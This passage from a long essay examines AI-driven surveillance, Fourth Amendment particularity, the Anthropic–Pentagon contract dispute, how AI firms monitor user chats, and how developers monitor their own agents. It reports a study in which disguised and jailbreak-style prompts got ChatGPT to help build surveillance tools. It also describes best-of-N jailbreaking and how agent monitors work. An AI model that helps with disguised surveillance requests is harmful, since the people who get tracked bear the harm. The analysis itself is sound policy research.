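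Finally, whoever controls a classifier can rewrite its categories. Training a dog to find a new substance takes weeks, and extending a hash list means adding particular files. Either change leaves some evidence of what the searcher was looking for. But a provider can redirect a language model by editing a sentence of its instructions, for example by changing "planning a poisoning" to "planning a strike". The model would read the same messages at the same cost, and users would notice no difference. *Caballes* assumed that the dog could reveal only drugs. A court could assume something similar about a classifier only if someone outside the company had checked its instructions and would know if they changed.

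## How many narrow queries can amount to general surveillance

Particularity limits what each search may cover but not how many searches police may run. A judge reviewing a geofence warrant application considers whether the area and time period fit the crime, but doesn't ask how many people in the city have already appeared in the results of earlier warrants. This gap mattered little while every search took up officers' time, because no police force had the staff to run very many.

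### What it costs to watch one person

In *Jones*, the GPS case, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the greatest protections of privacy used to be practical. Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases. In the framers' day, he joked, only "a very tiny constable" hiding in a coach could have tracked someone for 28 days. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of such tracking, with federal agents' time at $50 an hour.

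| Way of following one person | 28 days | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The GPS figure covers a $40 monthly fee and four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device. Following the same car with five other cars cost 770 times as much.

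Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what police would spend without it. Beepers pass this test because they cut the cost of a five-car team by only about 60 per cent, but GPS trackers fail it. This matches how the Supreme Court treated the two devices in *Knotts* and *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani answer the objection that the rule penalises police for being efficient by saying that efficiency is welcome but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

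They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that they compare each technique with the generation before it. Three successive techniques that each cut the cost to a fifth would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without any of them reaching the factor of ten.

Their figures also leave out the cost of reading what the tracker recorded, and language models reduce that cost. Suppose an investigator wants to know what is in 28 days of one person's records. The sizes below are rough guesses.

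| Records | Amount | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location every two minutes | 20,160 readings of 20 tokens | 403,000 |
| Messages, emails and chats | 100,000 words | 133,000 |
| Web searches | 1,100 searches of 10 tokens | 11,000 |
| Total | | 547,000 |

A small model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read all of this for about 5 cents, and a stronger one at $5 per million could read it for $2.74. A human agent reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours for the messages alone, or about $333 of paid time. The stronger model would read them for 67 cents, a 500-fold drop in cost that far exceeds the factor of ten. The small model could read the records of a city of one million people for about $55,000, while following them all with five cars each would cost $185 billion.

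This estimate doesn't include the cost of getting the records or checking the model's output for mistakes. But a company that already holds its users' chats pays nothing to get them, and a careless investigator may not check the output.

The Supreme Court anticipated this problem in *Knotts* (1983), when it said that different principles might apply to "dragnet-type law enforcement". Judge Richard Posner, who had defended the NSA's machine reading in 2005, took up the point in *United States v. Garcia* (2007). He wrote that GPS allowed wholesale surveillance, which had previously been too expensive. He thought it premature to rule that such surveillance could never be a search just because it was an efficient alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers".

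### Help with building the tools

Surveillance also used to require people who knew how to build the systems. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how much of that expertise a free chatbot provides. Between March and May 2026, Hussain submitted 110 requests through ChatGPT's public website, each in a fresh session without an account. The requests covered seven categories, including camera networks, profiles of individuals, monitoring software and automated surveillance.

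ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60 per cent) of the 55 requests written in plain language. Hussain retried the other 22 with a standard opening meant to get round the safeguards, and 8 of them succeeded. The remaining 55 requests used disguises such as fiction or a claim of official authority, and ChatGPT helped with 40 (73 per cent) of them. Of those 40 answers, 35 neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

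| Category | Requests | Share that got substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80% |
| Targeting individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 69% |
| Surveillance code | 17 | 65% |
| Automated, multi-step surveillance | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

These rates describe this set of requests, not ChatGPT's behaviour in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT itself, and some were for ordinary technical work that a legitimate security firm might do. One person scored the answers, although two AI judges agreed with the scores 85 to 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model the public site runs, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Hussain also didn't compare the answers with what a web search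 would find. He concedes that much of the information is already available in scattered form, but argues that ChatGPT makes it more usable by combining it and answering follow-up questions.

The chatbot gave the most help with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain attributes this to a failure to recognise the added risk of combining capabilities that look innocuous separately. Twelve requests are too few to establish this explanation, but if it is right, the chatbot's safeguards have the same gap as particularity, because they assess each part without considering what the parts add up to.

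### How the queries add up

The first step of the *Chatrie* warrant returned 19 people. Suppose police in a city of one million run many queries of that size. If one query returns a fraction *r* of the residents, each resident has a chance of 1 − *r* of escaping it, and a chance of (1 − *r*)ⁿ of escaping all *n* queries. The expected share of residents whom at least one query returns is therefore:

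share reached = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Here *r* is 19 in a million, or 0.000019.

| Queries | Share of residents returned at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 200,000 | 98% |

The formula assumes that the queries are independent and that every resident is equally likely to match each one. The 100,000 queries return 1.9 million results in total, but the number of residents they cover depends on how much those results overlap. With no overlap, about 52,600 queries would cover the whole city. If every query returned the same 19 people, the queries would cover only those 19, however many were run.

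Real queries would overlap a good deal, because delivery drivers and people who live in high-crime districts would match far more often than others. Suppose half the residents account for 95 per cent of the results. The 100,000 queries would then reach 97 per cent of that half and 17 per cent of the other half, or 57 per cent of the city. But the people in the first half would each come up 3.6 times on average, which would expose them to aggregation.

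Geofence warrants never came close to these numbers. If each of the roughly 11,000 that Google received in 2020 had returned 19 different people, they would have reached about 0.06 per cent of Americans. Police in our imaginary city would have to run 274 queries a day to reach 100,000 in a year. They couldn't do this if each query needed a sworn application, but software with direct access to the data could do it easily.

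These queries don't seem to amount to general surveillance if each one followed a real crime and police delete the data on uninvolved people when each case closes. Nobody chose whom to expose, and most residents appeared once, without a name, near a shop that someone had robbed. But if police keep all the results in one database, they end up with records on 85 per cent of the city, which no judge would have approved in a single warrant. A cumulative limit, such as the privacy budgets used in statistics, would restrict the total directly.

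### Standing queries

A standing query runs automatically on all new data, so one approval can produce an unlimited number of searches. On the same assumptions as before, a standing query that returned 19 residents a day would reach about 6,900 different people in a year, and a hundred such queries would reach half the city.

James Otis objected in 1761 that writs of assistance were perpetual. The Supreme Court made a similar objection in *Berger v. New York* (1967), when it struck down a state law that let police eavesdrop for two months under one order. The Court compared this to a series of searches on a single showing of probable cause.

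Some standing queries are well targeted. A bank might ask for an alert whenever someone uses a particular stolen card, a query that covers only that card and ends naturally when the card is cancelled. By contrast, one of the disguised requests in Hussain's study produced a working program that alerts managers whenever traffic on a company's network mentions unionisation. The program isn't limited to particular people and has no end date, and every employee is a potential match from the day they are hired. An expiry date would limit how long the program runs but not whom it covers.

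### Queries written by an agent

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to find out which employees might leak documents. The agent looks up who opened unfamiliar files last week, then which of those people emailed a private address, then which of them had complained about the company. It may run hundreds of queries like these. Each specifies files, dates and accounts, so an auditor who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

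The manager's instruction should be judged as the search, and it is general because it names no one and describes no known act. Lord Halifax's messengers also made many specific decisions about which drawers to open, but the fault was in their orders. Having to write down a reason restrains human investigators partly because it takes effort. The agent can write a plausible reason for each query with almost no effort, which makes the fault in the instruction harder to notice.

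An agent told to find out who sent a particular file to a newspaper on 3 May might run just as many queries. That is an ordinary investigation, because the queries all concern one known act and the agent can stop when it has the answer. So a company should approve the goal before the agent starts, and count how many people the queries return over the whole task.

### Chains in which each result justifies the next

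Investigators have always followed one lead to another, but suspicion can weaken along the chain even when each step looks equally reasonable. Suppose police start with a known fraudster, and anyone whom a participant's messages point to has a 60 per cent chance of being involved too. If nothing else connects these people to the fraud, the fourth person after the first fraudster has a 0.6⁴ chance of being involved, or about 13 per cent.

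Chains also spread quickly. If everyone has 40 contacts and nobody shares any, one step reaches 40 people, two steps 1,600 and three steps 64,000. The NSA's phone-records programme allowed three steps from a suspect's number until 2014, when the president reduced the limit to two. A numerical limit is crude but easy to check. A better rule would require fresh evidence at each step, such as a payment from the proceeds of the fraud, so that nobody becomes a suspect only through contact with another suspect.

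### What "mass domestic surveillance" covers

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over whether a contract should rule out this kind of surveillance. The Department had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to CBS News. In January 2026 it asked to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

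Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the surveillance exception on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but objected that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He warned that AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that, to the extent that this was legal, the law had not caught up with AI.

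Department officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that they had no interest in it. They thought a promise to obey the law was enough, and that military decisions belong to the president and the Department, not a technology company. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told Pirate Wires (2026) that domestic surveillance was other agencies' job. He also complained that he couldn't predict every exception a department of three million people might need. On purchased data, he pointed out that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. Pirate Wires reports that the Department uses commercial data to adapt its AI systems and understand how people generally behave.

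The two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance." The officials considered it illegal by definition, while Amodei was mainly worried about surveillance that was legal. The legality of that surveillance is itself disputed. Civil liberties groups have long argued that buying such data violates the Fourth Amendment, and the government has denied breaking any law, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

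Press accounts suggest that a dispute over purchased data ended the talks. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* cites a *New York Times* report that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise about unclassified commercial data. According to Dataconomy, Amodei said in a memo that the Department would have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

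That phrase is easier to apply than "mass domestic surveillance", which doesn't specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as mass. A database of everyone's phone locations is bulk data under the National Research Council's test because most people in it are not targets. But a ban on analysing it would also stop an officer from looking up one suspected spy, so Michael's complaint about exceptions is fair here. A better clause would have allowed queries about named suspects and limited how many other people the Department could search for or profile.

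### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on 28 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this wording didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

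On 2 March OpenAI added a clause under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The clause rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

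The revised contract therefore seems to give much of what Anthropic had asked for on bought data. It also drops the word "mass", so it could protect a single American. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose data turns up incidentally in a large dataset. For example, analysts hoping to find foreign spies might search bought location data for phones that visit a foreign embassy, and most of the phones might belong to Americans applying for visas. Each query has a foreign purpose, and a test of intent applies to one query at a time, with no limit on the total. The Department could therefore say that it isn't deliberately monitoring Americans, even if thousands of such queries eventually returned data on most of a city's residents.

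*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Fortune, 2026) also reports critics' objection that the policies behind the word "lawful" can change. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. It also runs the models on its own cloud, where it can use classifiers to check for violations, and it can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms. These measures offer more protection than a written promise alone. How well OpenAI could detect a long series of individually lawful queries depends on whether it examines the series or only the separate requests.

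### The lawsuits

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts. The formal notice followed on 4 March. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Michael wrote in an email that same day that "we are very close here" to agreeing on language. The next day he said publicly that there were no active negotiations.

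Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) found unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment and rejected the claim that officials genuinely feared sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department under the other law. In the majority's view, the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work.

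On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Both lawsuits are about the Department's power to exclude a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether the government may buy Americans' records in bulk and have a model read them.

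## How AI companies monitor their users

OpenAI uses software to scan ordinary ChatGPT conversations for misuse, and Anthropic does the same with Claude. Most people whose messages are scanned never hear about it. But if the software flags a conversation, an employee or contractor can read it, the company can ban the user and, in a small number of cases, it can contact the police.

### From a flag to the police

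OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of the monitoring process. Software uses classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) to examine what users write and how they behave. When it flags something, trained staff read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

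| Stage | Count | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Scanned | About 800 million weekly users in November 2025; no figure for the share of messages checked |
| Flags, including those based on several chats | Returned | None |
| Human review | Opened | None |
| Bans for violence | Opened, then banned | None |
| Referrals to police | Opened, then reported | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 |

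OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) gives the number of weekly users, which has grown since. The missing figures for flags and human review are the most important, because without them nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many harmless conversations its staff read for each dangerous one they find.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. The Center passes such reports to the police, and OpenAI explains that one user or one file can produce several. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, up from 75 in the previous six months. By number of reports, OpenAI's own monitoring gives the authorities far more information than official demands do.

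### Why providers look beyond single messages

Checking messages one at a time misses misuse split into harmless-looking pieces. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a cluster of accounts had used ChatGPT to write promotional text and ads for a dating service. According to Sophia (2026), the service was a scam that pressed Indonesian men into making large payments and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. A classifier given only one of the ads would have had little basis for flagging it.

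Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

Weak clues can also add up. Suppose one user in a million is preparing to steal a company's data and hold it to ransom, and such a person is one and a half times as likely as anyone else to send each of 40 messages. One message barely changes the odds. If the clues are independent, all 40 multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, so the odds that the sender is an extortionist become about 11 to 1. But the clues often aren't independent. For example, a security tester hired to probe the company's defences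 might well send all 40 messages.

The appeals court in Antoine Jones's case reasoned that the police should be restrained because a long series of records can reveal what single records do not. Providers see this mosaic effect as a reason to assemble the data. They are right that some misuse can't be detected otherwise. But software that can recognise a planned extortion from 40 innocuous messages could also recognise a pregnancy or a search for a new job, and it has to examine everyone's messages together to find the few that matter.

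Providers can reduce this exposure when they already have a lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Investigators who start from known posts can limit their search to accounts connected with those posts, but they still depend on records stored before the lead appeared.

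### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and responses for 30 days, even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The change first applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version with extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also lists their successors, up to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November.

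Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affects organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. It is narrow in one respect, because they can still have zero retention with older models, so a firm that uses one to summarise invoices is exempt. But the rule applies according to a model's capabilities, regardless of what the customer has done.

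Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, arguing that its safeguards can't detect best-of-N attacks, state-sponsored espionage or data extortion by examining one request at a time. Best-of-N attacks are a weak reason to keep data that long, because a program could count near-identical requests from one account over an hour or two and then delete them. Espionage and extortion are better reasons because those campaigns can last for weeks, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days instead of 10 or 90.

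Better detection will always be a reason to collect more data. An attacker can evade a 30-day window by spreading the work over three months, and can evade analysis of single accounts by opening several. If an attacker does half the work with Claude and half with ChatGPT, neither company sees the whole pattern. Each gap is a reason to keep data longer, link more accounts or share records between companies. Any limit therefore has to come from a judgment about how much privacy to give up.

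By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example when the automated systems have flagged something. A tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

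These are the kind of use restrictions Orin Kerr favours, and they should deter a curious employee. They do less to restrain the company, which decides what its software flags and what other reasons justify opening a conversation. The rule is bulk collection by the National Research Council's proportion test, since very few of these customers are suspects. Anthropic has also tried to reduce how much reviewers need to see, for example with Clio, a tool that summarises patterns of use without showing them individual conversations.

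Customers who owe confidentiality to someone else have an obvious objection to Anthropic's retention rule. A hospital may have promised patients that no outside company would keep their records, and the patients never agreed to the rule. Stored prompts can also leak, or become evidence in a lawsuit like the one over ChatGPT's logs. Anthropic accepts that privacy or regulatory obligations make retention difficult for some organisations, and is offering eligible ones a temporary return to zero data retention for their internal business applications. They are then meant to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

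Under the temporary exemption, Anthropic stops storing data but still runs classifiers on all traffic, and it can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. The exemption suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider retention necessary for every customer. A hospital whose identity and business are known to Anthropic is probably less likely to run an extortion campaign than someone who opened an account yesterday. Using such differences in risk to decide whose data to keep would make the rule more targeted, but it would also favour large, established customers.

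### A million false flags

Suppose a provider's users send a billion messages, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are harmful. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce 950 true flags and about a million false ones. A reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 harmless messages for each harmful one. At a minute per message, reading all the flagged messages would take about 2,100 eight-hour working days.

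The false flags outnumber the true ones because harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless message in a million, a false-positive rate 1,000 times lower.

A second stage can help a great deal. If *h* is the fraction of messages that are harmful, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two stages' detection rates, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their false-positive rates, then for independent stages:

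share of flags that are true = *hd*₁*d*₂ / (*hd*₁*d*₂ + (1 − *h*)*f*₁*f*₂)

The table assumes that every stage has the same error rates as the first.

| Independent stages | True flags | False flags | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Three | 857 | 1 | 99.9% |

The cost is that each stage also misses some harmful messages, 97 of them after two stages and 143 after three.

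The stages are seldom independent in practice. Two classifiers that process the same text, and may have been trained on similar examples, tend to make the same mistakes. The second stage also receives only messages that the first flagged as dangerous, including harmless ones such as a murder scene from a novel. If the second stage wrongly confirms a fifth of the first stage's false flags instead of one in 1,000, it leaves 200,000 false flags beside the 903 true ones, and only about one flag in 220 is correct.

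A second stage of review corrects more errors if it uses different evidence from the first. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, which should clear many people whom another classifier would flag again. But reducing false accusations this way may require more intrusion on the people whom the software has flagged. A novelist flagged by mistake, for example, is best protected from a wrongful ban if a stranger reads more of her chats.

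False flags affect a much larger share of users than of messages. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year, and a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about seven of them. If the errors fell at random, fewer than one such user in 1,000 would go a year without a false flag. In practice, the errors would fall more heavily on novelists, nurses and security testers, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect.

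A provider can partly compensate by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may also pause an account after several such chats. Ending one chat is a mild consequence and doesn't require an employee to read it. But several flags on the same account may repeat the same mistake, so the novelist could temporarily lose her account because she spent a week on one chapter.

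Monitoring systems also miss real cases. In October 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* covered a report that ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards had failed to alert parents. Lowering a classifier's threshold would catch more of these cases but also produce more false flags.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about a user who posed an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It did not report users who seemed likely to harm themselves, because it considered those conversations uniquely private. Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious to learn that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them.

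Jesse Van Rootselaar, one of the users OpenAI had considered reporting, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. The company's software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to act, The Standard reports. OpenAI banned the account but decided it did not meet the threshold for a referral (Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026)).

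On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned Van Rootselaar's account. She added that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would report the same account if it were discovered today.

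The letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, to reassess the thresholds its software uses, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April (Fortune, 2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

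The case is weaker evidence for more scanning than it first appears. OpenAI's software found the first account, and employees read the messages and worried about them, but the company chose not to report a person it had already identified. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, but the remedy for that is to link accounts that belong to the same person, which also makes it harder for any banned user to return anonymously.

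*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation, which alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and helped her fix a problem with one. A model that refused such requests might have prevented some of the harm without any monitoring of her chats.

### Two hundred referrals

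OpenAI first reported a figure for the new approach in "Community safety report and new protections for teens", the post that announced the automatic ending of chats. The company made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September 2026. Even using the older figure of 800 million weekly users, that is roughly one referral for every four million users.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. The company also didn't say which countries' police received the referrals or how many led to arrests. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing these details.

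The post linked to news reports of two cases as examples of referrals that helped. In one, police accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

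His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies can show whether he and the chatbot were writing a story or whether it encouraged him. The case might be a murder that OpenAI helped prevent or a serious misreading of a conversation, and we can't tell which from the number of referrals.

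### Reporting earlier

The argument for earlier reporting is that a provider sees only a small part of a person's life. The police may know that a user owns guns or has threatened a neighbour, so they may see urgency in a message that a reviewer finds ambiguous. A company that waits for explicit plans will miss people who never describe their plans to a chatbot. An unnecessary visit from the police is also usually much less serious than a school shooting.

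OpenAI set a high threshold because broader alerts could do unintended harm. An armed officer at the door can frighten or injure someone who was only venting, and a lower threshold would expose many more people to this risk. Suppose 5,000 users a year write equally alarming messages, and five of them would go on to attack someone. Reporting all 5,000 would give the police a chance to prevent five attacks, but it would also make suspects of 4,995 people who would have hurt nobody. The case for earlier reporting depends heavily on the proportion of reported users who would attack someone, which OpenAI could help estimate by publishing what police found after each referral.

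People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts would then lose a possible way to get help, and the police would lose the information too. The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be largest among the people a provider most wants to reach.

The other worry is that chat becomes a way for police to gather information about users. O'Leary's letter promised to work with the Canadian government on the criteria for referrals. This seems reasonable after eight deaths, but it gives officials influence over when a company reports its own users. If officials also influence what the classifiers look for, they gain some of the benefits of a search that might require a warrant if they did it themselves. In the United States, a company that searches under this kind of influence could count as the government's agent.

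Earlier reporting is easiest to defend when a trained reviewer has already read the chats and believes someone may be in serious danger. Lowering the threshold for reporting at that point exposes no additional users to scanning, and the company reports one person for a stated reason. It is much harder to defend scanning for new categories of people, such as drug users or undocumented migrants, just because they interest the police.

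### Reading chats to grade the chatbot

People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons other than suspicion. In September 2026 *404 Media* reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, in an effort codenamed Project Lily. The contractors don't see usernames, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). But above the prompt they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live.

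OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information. OpenAI (2025) described the filter as better than the industry's leading tools, but acknowledged that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. These limits matter more because the summary condenses facts from many conversations into a few lines. Such details can identify someone even when their name is missing, as the re-identified interviews with scientists showed.

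A safety reviewer opens a chat because something in it raised concern, whereas a contractor may open one because OpenAI needs examples of ordinary use. By the standard of particularity, the contractor has less reason to read any given person's chat. The contractor also has less power over that person, because contractors judge the chatbot's reply and don't decide whether to ban the user or call the police.

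Contractors could still read many people's conversations. If 300 contractors each rated 50 conversations a day, they would read 75,000 in a five-day week. OpenAI hasn't published how many conversations its contractors read or how many its safety staff read, so users can't tell which group is more likely to read theirs.

Other AI companies also review users' conversations. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic says it removes account identifiers before reviewing conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting. In 2025, reporters asked Meta about contractors who had seen users' private information. Meta said it limited what contractors saw but allowed some to see personal information for work on personalising its AI (Fortune, 2025).

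Consent is a better justification than safety for having people read chats to evaluate a model, because a provider can use conversations from people who have agreed to share them. OpenAI did not answer when *404 Media* asked where it had told users that humans might read their chats, though it later pointed to a help page. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them. Under that rule, a company must tell users beforehand that a contractor may read their chats, even if it removes their names first.

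## Monitoring AI systems instead of people

An employee who learns that software reads all her messages has good reason to object. An AI agent that sorts invoices doesn't seem to have any, and many people would accept monitoring of agents that they would never accept for staff. The argument for treating the two differently is short:

1. Particularity exists to protect people from searches that nobody had a good reason to make.
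2. An AI system has no privacy to lose.
3. So a developer needs no particular reason to monitor an AI system, and may monitor all of its systems all the time.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that monitoring an AI system exposes nobody else. This is true for some agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of its always-on agents, called dots, on 50,000 simulated emails. A monitor could read every word of that test without learning anything about a real person. The premise is usually false once an agent starts doing somebody's work.

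### Why developers monitor everything

AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI labs, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). One reason is that developers rarely have a suspect. Thousands of sessions may run on the same model, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will delete the wrong files. If developers had to suspect a session before monitoring it, they would start monitoring after the damage was done.

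OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. It widened the coverage after a July 2026 hack that involved a swarm of its own agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is expensive. But blanket monitoring of staff would also frighten and insult innocent people, and a developer who accepts the second premise doesn't count any such harm to agents.

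### What developers monitor and who can read it

An agent's actions are the most visible part of its work. It mostly acts through tool calls, which are requests to another program to open a file, run code or send an email. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. A model produces both from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

OpenAI first monitors its internal agents with classifiers that check the activations at every token the model produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes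 that the alarm is false. By November 2026 the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

An earlier version of this system, which monitored internal coding agents, sent few sessions to a person. IT Brief Australia reports that the system scanned tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at the highest level.

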